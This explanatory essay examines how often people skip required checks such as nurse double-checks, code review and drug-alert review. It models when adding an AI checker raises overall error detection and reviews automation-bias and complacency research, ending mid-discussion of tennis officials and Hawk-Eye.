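# Handing neglected checks to AI and what it does to human checking

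## Which checks do people skip, and what changes when an AI does them?

In many kinds of skilled work, one person checks what another has done. A second programmer reads a software change before it goes live, a second nurse confirms a drug dose, and an editor looks up a citation. Employers and professional bodies require many of these checks, but people under pressure often skip them or do them without paying much attention. Software companies and hospitals now give some of this checking to artificial intelligence (AI). Whether fewer errors get through depends on how well the AI checks and on how it affects people's own checking.

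In software, a colleague has to approve a programmer's change before it joins the product, and a colleague with a full queue will often approve a short change after a glance. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic announced a reviewing tool that it sells, describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine, the kind that normally gets a quick approval. A team of AI agents flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the fault alone.

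Anthropic, which sells an AI code review tool, reports that the share of its own code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% before it used the tool to 54% with it. The second figure presumably counts the AI's own comments, so the rise doesn't show whether the company's engineers now read their colleagues' code any more or less closely than before.

### The terms

A skipped check is a verification step that the rules or good practice call for but that people omit or perform only as a formality. A check performed as a formality leaves the same signature or green tick as a real one. An independent check is one that the checker makes without first seeing the conclusion of the person or system being checked. For example, a nurse checks a dose independently by working it out from the prescription, but not by nodding when someone asks, "Five millilitres, yes?"

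A check's detection rate is the share of errors it catches. A false alarm is a warning about sound work. Neither the detection rate nor the number of false alarms means much alone, because a checker that objected to everything would catch every error but be useless for telling errors from sound work.

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed software change before it is accepted. Programmers call this change a pull request or, at Meta, a diff. A revert undoes an accepted change, usually because the change caused a problem. The equivalent aid in medicine is clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings, findings or suggestions about a particular patient. Pop-up warnings about drugs that interact badly are a familiar example, and hospitals had them by 2000, long before today's AI.

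Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, use several terms to describe problems with automated aids. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less because it has usually been right. Vigilance is sustained attention to rare signals over a long period. Deskilling is a decline in what a person can do without the aid after using it for some time.

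AI checking human work and people checking AI work carry different risks, though people often treat them as the same. When software checks a doctor's prescription for a dangerous dose, the doctor has already thought about the patient. The main danger is that the doctor takes the lack of a warning to mean the prescription is safe. An engineer reading over a program written by an AI agent may never have worked through the problem, and the main danger is accepting a wrong answer that looks finished. A single pull request can involve both situations, if an AI writes it, an AI reviews it and a person then approves it, so evidence about one should be applied carefully to the other.

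### How much checking people did without AI

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Nurses skipped or did not complete the check for 231 of these (6.5%), and only 36 (1.0%) received an independent check. For the remaining 92.5%, the first nurse had shared information that could sway the second, which the researchers call priming.

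The primed checks showed no clear benefit. A reviewer who did not know how nurses had checked each dose identified errors by comparing what the observers saw with the patient's record. Where policy required a double-check, doses that got one had nearly the same odds of an error as doses that did not (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), though the interval is also consistent with a modest benefit. Where policy left the choice open, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and errors were less likely in those (odds ratio 0.71). But nurses chose which doses to double-check, and those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

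*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in observational studies at other hospitals, nurses carried out the required double-check for anywhere from roughly half of doses to almost all. At one British children's hospital in the review, staff followed 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, though that is surely the step where a second person's check is most useful. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation of opioid administration in which participants performed a median of only one of the seven items on the double-check list.

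These gaps matter only if a proper check would have caught something. A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, put 82 nurses through simulated medication rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. Only experienced nurses did better in pairs, catching 82.5% compared with 63.2% alone. Among nurses with under five years' experience, pairs did no better than single checkers. So the independent check that the Australian nurses almost never made helps, but less reliably than the policies assume.

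Hand-washing is a required safety step that staff can easily skip, though it is not a check on anyone's work, and hospitals have recorded it on a much larger scale than any study of double-checking. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, analysed 13.7 million occasions on which 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals should have cleaned their hands. Units on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read the workers' radio badges, so the data did not depend on an observer, as Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift* explains. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points between the beginning and end of a 12-hour shift. It was about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on a US government patient-safety site,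 so staff missed more than half of the occasions even when they were fresh.

Prescribing software checks for problems and alerts the clinician, who usually overrides the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and for 37.7% nobody recorded a reason. An override is weaker evidence of neglect than a missing double-check, because the clinician may have read the warning and rightly dismissed it. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, a range too wide to put much trust in any single figure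 for "ignored warnings".

According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), Google requires at least one other engineer to review every change to its main body of code. Rules are looser for open-source packages, the free components from which most modern software is partly built. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) traced the changed lines in 24,610 updates to some of the most downloaded packages in four public registries. In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code had been reviewed. Only 11% of updates were fully reviewed, and 36.5% had no review.

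Those figures could be too high or too low. Imtiaz and Williams counted a change as reviewed if someone other than the author had merged or committed it, and about 40% of the changes they counted qualified that way, with no formal review on record. People may have actually read even fewer changes than the figures suggest. But a few of the 96 maintainers who answered their survey said review had taken place where the tool could not detect it, and others were sole maintainers with no colleague to ask.

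Approvals given without reading the change are much harder to detect than missing reviews, and early data are thin. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, added explicit approvals only in 2016, and none of the projects in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) used them consistently. Researchers have mostly relied on reading samples of reviews instead. In *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues read 100 reviews from OpenStack, a large open-source project. They found shallow comments in 14 and low participation, which includes slow replies as well as missing ones, in 32. *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells* (2021) found at least one bad practice in 72.2% of 226,292 reviews, but it counted many kinds of bad practice, so that figure isn't a rate of skipped checks.

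The most direct numbers on wordless approval come from Reviewsaur, which sells a code review tool and so has a stake in them. *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) tracked 41 repositories, or code collections, and reported that 56.6% of approvals in 2019 and 50% in 2022 were wordless, excluding trivial changes and the work of bots. The company concedes that a silent reviewer may have read the code and discussed it elsewhere. Roughly half is therefore a fair guess at how often approvals in busy public projects left no trace of engagement before AI tools spread, but not at how often reviewers failed to read the code.

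Less thorough code review is associated with more defects. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) summarises a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, which found more defects after release in components that had often been reviewed with little participation. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) covers another study, which found that fewer reviewers had examined the files that later proved defective, and that they had worked through them faster. Both findings are correlations, and neglected parts of a program may be prone to defects for reasons that better review would not have fixed.

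### Why people skip

Time pressure is the cause with the best evidence. The decline that Dai and colleagues measured was steeper when work was more intense, and compliance recovered after longer breaks between shifts. In *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, compliance held at about 40% until staff faced 30 occasions to clean their hands each hour, then dropped by about 1% for each further one. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* links fuller wards to lower compliance. Zhao and colleagues include a survey of 48 British children's nurses, in which 85% named interruptions as a barrier to double-checking and 83% named workload and staff shortages.

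Programmers give less attention to later files in a code review. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an online experiment, participants reviewed a change with two planted defects, and the researchers varied which file came first. Thirty-four people found one of the defects when its file came first, and only 18 found it when the file came last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in project records, where each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that a given file receives any comment by about 8.7%. If that ratio holds throughout, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. A reviewer can therefore skip most of a check and still believe they did it. Comments are an imperfect measure of checking, though, since more than 57% of the well-commented files near the top later needed a bug fix.

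Errors are also rare, or at least make up little of what checkers find. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites Microsoft data indicating that only about 15% of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect. Someone who checks the same kind of work every day and nearly always finds it sound will come to expect it to be. This is the same vigilance problem long seen in people who watch radar screens. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses said they were less likely to ask for a second check on a drug they gave often, and that some treat the whole procedure as automatic.

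Skipping a check usually has no consequences for the person who skips it. Even if the work was flawed, the harm may surface weeks later and somewhere else. In *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, observers in four hospital units saw staff clean their hands on 61.7% of the occasions when doing so would protect the staff themselves, and on 42.5% of those when it would protect the patient. *Internet of things in healthcare for patient safety* describes another hospital, where hand hygiene compliance rose while nurses received daily feedback and fell after managers stopped it. Sensors were breaking in the same period, so the lost feedback may not explain the whole fall.

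Having a second checker can also make checks less thorough. In the 2026 simulation trial, early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair and knew that a colleague would check after them. Psychologists call this social loafing. Trust has a similar effect without any laziness. Nurses in one study were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* describes senior developers who accept each other's changes at once to "satisfy the process". Developers at Google choose their own reviewers, and may send simple changes to less thorough ones. Junior nurses also hesitate to challenge a senior's preparation, even when they are the ones checking it.

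Finally, many checks are worthless in a given case. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 medication alerts and rated only 7.3% clinically relevant. The share among all alerts is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. But volume alone can lead people to skip checks. The software at the two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and nobody can read each one carefully and also treat patients.

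### When skipping is sensible

Some skipping is therefore a reasonable use of time, and many practitioners defend it on those grounds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that nurses who depart from policy at the bedside may be adapting rationally, trading thoroughness for speed where the risk looks low. Of the 75 developers surveyed in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, over 90% valued code review. Yet 56% of those in industry and 41% of those in open source would let engineers commit code without it when the project required it, for instance to fix a program that no longer builds. Projects that accept code from AI agents also seem to choose what to review according to risk. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some changes unreviewed did so for 69% of the agents' changes to tests but 25% of their bug fixes.

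Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double-check at 6.4 minutes. Suppose that one dose in a hundred carries a serious error, and that an independent second check adds the 11 percentage points of detection seen in the simulation trial. By a rough calculation, a ward would then have to spend over 90 hours double-checking about 900 doses to catch one more error. For a drug that can kill a newborn, that time is plainly well spent. For a mild painkiller it may not be, and the nurses could do more good elsewhere. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that double-checking the preparation of only high-alert drugs detected errors better than double-checking everything, though units may differ in how well they count their errors.

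The weakness in this defence is that people have to judge which checks are safe to skip before they have looked, and they are sometimes wrong. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined a sample of drug-interaction alerts overridden by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode the most, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of harms such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic was one line long and looked harmless, so any sensible rule for saving reviewers' time would have let it skip review.

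### Two predictions about AI checkers

An AI reviewer reads a one-line change as readily as a large one, and does so as readily at the end of a shift as at the start. One prediction is that AI will examine what nobody was examining while people go on checking what they checked before, so the number of errors caught will rise by roughly what the AI adds. The low figures for human checking support this prediction, because people were doing so little checking that little of it could be lost. Some supporters of this view expect human checking to improve as well. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes developers who want AI to take over the routine parts of review so that they can focus on the parts that need judgement.

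The rival prediction is that AI will replace the checking people still do. Most of the reasons people skip checks grow stronger once an AI has already checked. The queue is as long as ever (longer, where AI also writes the code), the remaining errors are rarer, and people can always count on another check besides their own. If nurses check less carefully because a colleague will check next, engineers may well do the same after an AI has reviewed the code, as experiments on automation bias suggest. The AI would then have to catch enough errors to make up for the ones people no longer catch. Teams could also lose some of the other benefits of review, because, as Houck points out, it is how they share knowledge and how junior engineers learn to think like experienced ones.

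The two predictions differ about what people do, so counting the AI's findings can't show which is right. We would expect Anthropic's rise from 16% to 54% under either prediction.

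## When does an added AI check catch more errors overall?

A short formula covers both predictions. Suppose that people really check a share c of cases and catch a share h of the errors in the cases they check. Without an AI, they catch c × h, or ch, of all errors. Now an AI checks every case and catches a share a of the errors, and the share of cases that people check changes from c to c′. An error gets through only if the AI misses it, which has probability 1 − a, and people miss it too, which has probability 1 − c′h. If the misses are independent, meaning that people are no likelier to miss an error because the AI missed it, the two probabilities multiply. The share of errors caught is then

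1 − (1 − a)(1 − c′h).

This expands to a + (1 − a)c′h, which is the AI's catches plus whatever people find among the errors it missed. The second part can't be negative, so detection never falls below a. If a is greater than ch, the team catches more errors than before even if people stop checking. If a is smaller than ch, people have to keep doing some checking for the team to catch as many errors as before.

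If people still open every case but read less carefully, h falls instead of c, and the formula gives the same result as if they had checked fewer cases. The formula also assumes that someone acts on every true warning, which is optimistic, since clinicians often override medication alerts. If a team wrongly dismissed half of the true warnings from an AI that catches 50% of errors, a should be 0.25.

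### A negligent team and a diligent team

The table applies the formula to two imaginary teams, using illustrative numbers. In both, a person who really checks a case catches 60% of its errors (h = 0.6), and the AI catches 50% (a = 0.5).

| Team and response to the AI | Cases people check, before and after | Errors caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent team, checks less | 40% → 10% | 24% → 53% |
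| Negligent team, uses freed time to check more | 40% → 60% | 24% → 68% |
| Diligent team, checks less | 95% → 10% | 57% → 53% |
| Diligent team, checks as before | 95% → 95% | 57% → 79% |

The same AI and the same collapse in human effort more than double the number of errors the negligent team catches, because its people did little checking to begin with, but slightly reduce the number the diligent team catches. The diligent team catches more errors than before only if its people still check at least 23% of cases.

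A value of 0.5 for a is realistic for hard software faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. At its high effort setting, the model rejected 30 of the 55 faulty changes and 2 of the 35 sound ones. At low effort, it rejected only 18 of the faulty ones. The true detection rate may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 faulty changes the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review.

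The diligent team's small loss might still be worth accepting. Suppose one change in ten is faulty and a review takes 20 minutes. For every 100 changes, the team then saves about 28 hours and lets through 0.4 more errors, so reviewing less saves time overall unless an error that gets through takes more than about 70 hours to put right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this figure the break-even defect cost. It leaves out time spent on the AI's false alarms, and perhaps no number of saved hours would justify an extra error in a drug dose.

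Lijo also works out how much checking is worth doing, and finds that adding an AI check can save time without reducing the errors that get through. In his model, a longer look is more likely to find a fault, but each extra minute helps less. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, missing it wastes 600, and 10% of the work is faulty, a well-informed checker should spend about 12 minutes on each item and will let faults through in 0.85% of items. If an AI removes half of the faults first, the checker should spend about nine minutes on each item, and will still let faults through in 0.85% of them.

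Lijo wrote the model for people checking AI drafts, but the arithmetic depends only on how likely each item is to be faulty. It also shows how overconfidence could make an AI check harmful. A checker who thought the AI had left faults in only 0.5% of items would sensibly skip checking, and the full 5% would get through, about six times as many as before the AI check was added.

### Errors that the AI never catches

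The average detection rate can rise even as a team catches fewer errors of one kind. Suppose half of the negligent team's errors are coding slips, of which the AI catches 90%, and half are misunderstandings of what the customer wanted, of which it catches none. The team used to catch 24% of each. Once its people check only 10% of cases, it catches 90.6% of the slips but only 6% of the misunderstandings.

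Overall detection has doubled, from 24% to 48%, but total harm may have grown. About 67 fewer of every 100 slips get through, but 18 more of every 100 misunderstandings do. Total harm rises if a misunderstanding is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as a slip (66.6 ÷ 18). For the diligent team, which used to catch 57% of each, the threshold is about two-thirds, so it is worse off even if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

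AI reviewers rarely catch some real errors. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to instruction files, the plain-language documents that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. They collected 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised, such as factual errors and outdated or unnecessary rules. Three AI reviewing tools, each given the whole project, raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns. The tools ran on models older than today's best. Human review was also unreliable, since 71.9% of the changes received no substantive review.

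The gap is smaller for ordinary code. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools' comments led to fixes for 20% to 32% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. Both studies score the AI against people's comments, so problems that people overlooked don't count toward its score, and *Code Review Agent Benchmark* found the tools' other comments useful. The low scores are better evidence that people and AI notice different things than that AI notices little.

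A better AI doesn't help with errors of a kind it can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, AI-only review brought only 21 jurisdictions to their target. When staff also did ordinary reviews of cases the AI had not flagged, 27 reached it. For a team that has been neglecting its checks, the few that people still do are therefore most useful on the kinds of error the AI misses.

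### When people and the AI miss the same errors

A person and an AI often don't miss errors independently. An error buried in a long, confusing change is hard for a person to find and may be hard for an AI too. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi studied this problem in breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on X-rays (*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, 2003). If the person and the machine look separately, the probability that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other, and negative when each does well on the cases the other finds hard.

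The negligent team that used its freed time to check 60% of cases caught 68% of errors. That figure can change if the AI catches 90% of one half of the errors and 10% of the other half, even though a is still 0.5. If people also find the AI's easy half easier, catching 90% of it and 30% of the rest in the cases they check, the team's detection falls to 61%. If they instead catch 30% of the AI's easy half and 90% of the rest, it rises to 75%. The average catch rates of the AI and of the people checking are the same in all three cases.

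Overlap between the errors people catch and those the AI catches matters less when people hardly check. With c′ at 0.1, people catch 6% of errors, so the team catches between 50% (if the AI also catches all of those) and 56% (if it catches none of them). The negligent team therefore improves whatever the overlap. If the diligent team keeps checking 95% of cases, its total could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, so the AI's benefit depends almost entirely on whether it catches what people miss.

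Strigini and colleagues also show that improving the software can have very little effect on how many cancers readers miss. In their numerical example, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and readers miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the readers' miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers without a prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The inputs were invented, though the researchers considered them realistic in scale.

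Measurements of how much errors overlap suggest that adding a person to an AI check often helps more than adding a second AI. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. The models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's. On the hardest fakes, though, people did no better than chance, so the independence of their errors was of little use.

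Two AIs from one developer may overlap even more in what they miss. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), one detector of AI-written text missed 36% of the texts that another detector from the same developer missed, but only 4% of those it caught. Running the same reviewer twice may add nothing. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, no verdict changed. Systems with different designs do better. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six systems looking for planted errors in astrophysics papers and found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.54 between the errors they caught.

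### False alarms

Suppose an AI reviews 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. It gives 8 true warnings and 18 false ones, so only 31% of its warnings are correct. If only one change in 100 were faulty, about 4% of the same AI's warnings would be correct, and engineers would soon learn to expect false alarms.

The share of warnings that are true therefore depends on how many errors the work contains, as well as on the AI. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker that found 60% of planted mistakes. When it checked 60 published AI papers, human researchers confirmed 263 of its 316 warnings (83%). That is more than four confirmed mistakes per paper, so the checker had many real mistakes to find. The Opus reviewer that Shen and colleagues tested gave few false alarms, but if one change in ten were faulty, only about half of its warnings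 would be true.

False alarms also use up time people would spend checking. If a review takes 20 minutes and each warning takes ten to resolve, the 26 warnings take as much time as 13 reviews. With no extra hours, the negligent team would have to cut its reviews from 40 to 27 per 100 changes, even if nobody had become complacent. With an AI that catches 80% of errors, the team would still catch 83%, far more than before, provided that people took every warning seriously.

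A developer can usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but the AI will then miss more errors. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and machines pick out signals from noise, describes this trade-off and measures a checker's ability as d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The AI with 80% detection and 20% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.7. If its developer reduced false alarms to 5% without changing that ability, the AI would catch about 52% of errors.

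On the same 100 changes, the quieter setting gives about ten warnings, about five of which are true. The louder setting flags three more errors. But if its 18 false alarms led people to investigate fewer than about 64% of its warnings, they would find fewer errors than if they investigated every warning from the quieter setting.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for cockpits, factories and power plants, where an automated monitor alerts a human one. They treated the person and the machine as two noisy channels whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best results for the machine alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms, so the best threshold depends on how much other work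 that person has. A company makes the same mistake when it picks an AI reviewer by its benchmark score, because that score measures the AI alone.

### Redundant safeguards

Engineers have long added backups for the same reason that a team adds an AI check. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that if two independent parts each fail once in 10,000 uses, both should fail together only once in 100 million. Real backups often do worse than this. In 1996, a number too large for the software shut down both the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer and its identical backup, and the rocket broke up. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) say in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that backups rarely fail independently, but that adding one still generally makes failure less likely.

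The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) went further and argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. Writing about guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, he described three ways adding guards could backfire. Each has a counterpart in AI checking.

One risk is the common-mode error, a fault that disables every safeguard at once. In Sagan's example, an aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the others, so beyond some number each extra engine adds more danger than safety. An AI reviewer could do something similar by persuading a person to drop a correct objection, which is a commission error. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the AI never makes people's judgement worse.

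Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, another name for the social loafing seen among early-career nurses. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that it helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently installed upside down even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. The damage from shirking depends on how quickly effort falls as people are added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that in Sagan's model a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. If each addition instead cuts effectiveness by 15% of its current level, it never reaches zero.

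These assumptions give similar results for two checkers. If the guards' chances combine as in the formula for errors, a pair is 84% effective on Sagan's assumption and 87% on Bunn's, both above 75%. An AI also doesn't slacken because a person will check after it. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that common-mode errors could reduce security, while shirking mainly wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Yellman replied in *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. The arithmetic supports Sagan's critics when a team was checking little to begin with.

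The remaining mechanism, overcompensation, is harder to dismiss. People who feel safer take more risks, so a software team with an AI reviewer may release more or larger changes. The negligent team went from missing 76% of errors to missing 47%. If it then produced 1.6 times as many errors, the same number would reach users as before, even though its detection rate had more than doubled.

### What an organisation would have to measure

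A real organisation would need values for a, c, h and c′, and a new value for h once the AI is in use. It would need separate values for each important kind of error, along with how common and how serious each kind is. It would also need to know the false-alarm rate, the time each warning takes, the share of true warnings that people act on, and whether the volume of work has grown.

Planting known errors among sound cases is the most direct way to measure detection. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend testing people with the AI, people without it, and the AI alone. If the person's evidence and the AI's are independent and the person uses both fully, their squared d′ values add up to the squared d′ of the two together. For example, a person who catches 60% of errors with 10% false alarms and an AI that catches 80% with 20% should together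 catch about 84% with 10%. A lower result means that their evidence overlaps or that people aren't fully using the AI's, perhaps because they simply defer to it. The sum is exact only if the AI reports a graded score, since a pass or fail result loses some information. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, d′ is uncertain by about 0.5 in either direction.

Planted errors test only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so the organisation also has to examine a random sample of work that nobody flagged. Agreement between checkers cannot replace that sample. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers and experts accept 120 of those. The AIs could have found anywhere from 13% to all of the acceptable papers. If the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, an expert who read 192 of the 800 rejected papers would expect to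 find at least 36 acceptable ones.

The organisation should measure c and h before it switches the AI on. Afterwards, it can only learn how its people check without the AI by withholding the AI from a random share of cases, and by then they may be out of practice.

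## Do people check less once a machine checks too?

Whether adding an AI check is worthwhile depends partly on how much people still check once it is in place, which no formula can predict. Psychologists began measuring how people's checking changes in the early 1990s, using cockpit monitoring systems far simpler than today's AI. Their experiments, and some later ones on office work, found that people check less carefully when a machine is also checking. Studies of tennis umpires, journals and conference reviewers found no such decline. Comparing the two sets of studies helps show when to expect a decline.

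### Cockpit experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Their volunteers supervised an automated monitoring system that sometimes failed, while also doing other flight tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the consistent system were detecting substantially fewer failures than the others. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught failures efficiently with either system. The consistent system therefore led people to check less only when other work competed for their attention.

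Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then compared people with and without an aid in a flight experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

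The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. It gave a wrong instruction for another six, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (commission errors), although the correct reading was on the screen.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events the aid got right, about two fewer of those it failed to announce, and about four fewer of those it got wrong. At those rates, an aid with the same mix of failures would do more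 harm than good only if it failed on more than about one event in five.

Adding a second person didn't help. In a follow-up with 144 students, which Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, 48 students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and the researchers found no difference between pairs and individuals. Pairs would have missed only about 0.6 if each member had been as watchful as a person alone and the two had missed events independently. With 48 crews of each kind, a gap that large would have been hard to overlook. The co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so workload may explain some of the shortfall and social loafing the rest.

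In their 2010 review of these findings, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people give less to the one a machine seems to be handling, and they may then miss a failure or follow bad advice. People can also look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows, so a record of where they looked may overstate how much they checked. In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, experts as well as novices showed both complacency and automation bias.

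### Letters, job applications and emissions tables

Dennis Galletta and colleagues found a similar problem in a small proofreading experiment, *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?* (2005). Students corrected a business letter with or without a word processor's spelling and grammar checker, which underlined suspect words and phrases. Without the checker, students with high verbal test scores finished with about five errors and those with lower scores with about 12. With it, the two groups finished with about 16 and 17. The checker hurt the skilled readers more because they caught more errors without it, much like the diligent team in the earlier table.

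Better software can make people even less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. He gave some of them an algorithm's recommendations and randomly varied how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the better algorithm assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, so automation bias is not limited to beginners.

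The largest of the office experiments tested what makes people correct a machine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables. Half of the workers had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and the other half only had to mark it as wrong.

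The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so takes extra effort. That is accurate but incomplete, because workers who had to supply a value accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they took.

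Workers' attitudes mattered more than the extra typing. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the right ones, but were still more accurate overall. But many of the errors people missed had little to do with trust or laziness. Workers caught 82% of errors in which the suggestion garbled a number, and only 31% of those they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how carefully the same people would have worked without them.

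### Umpires, authors and reviewers

Professional tennis began using Hawk-Eye to check officials' calls in 2006. The system uses cameras to reconstruct where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker. Officials make their call without seeing the reconstruction. A player can then challenge the call, and everyone in the stadium sees the reconstruction on a screen. If the reconstruction contradicts the call, the call is overturned.

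In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (first circulated as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) measured how tennis officials responded to Hawk-Eye review. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could judge officials by the same standard with and without review. They compared 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it.

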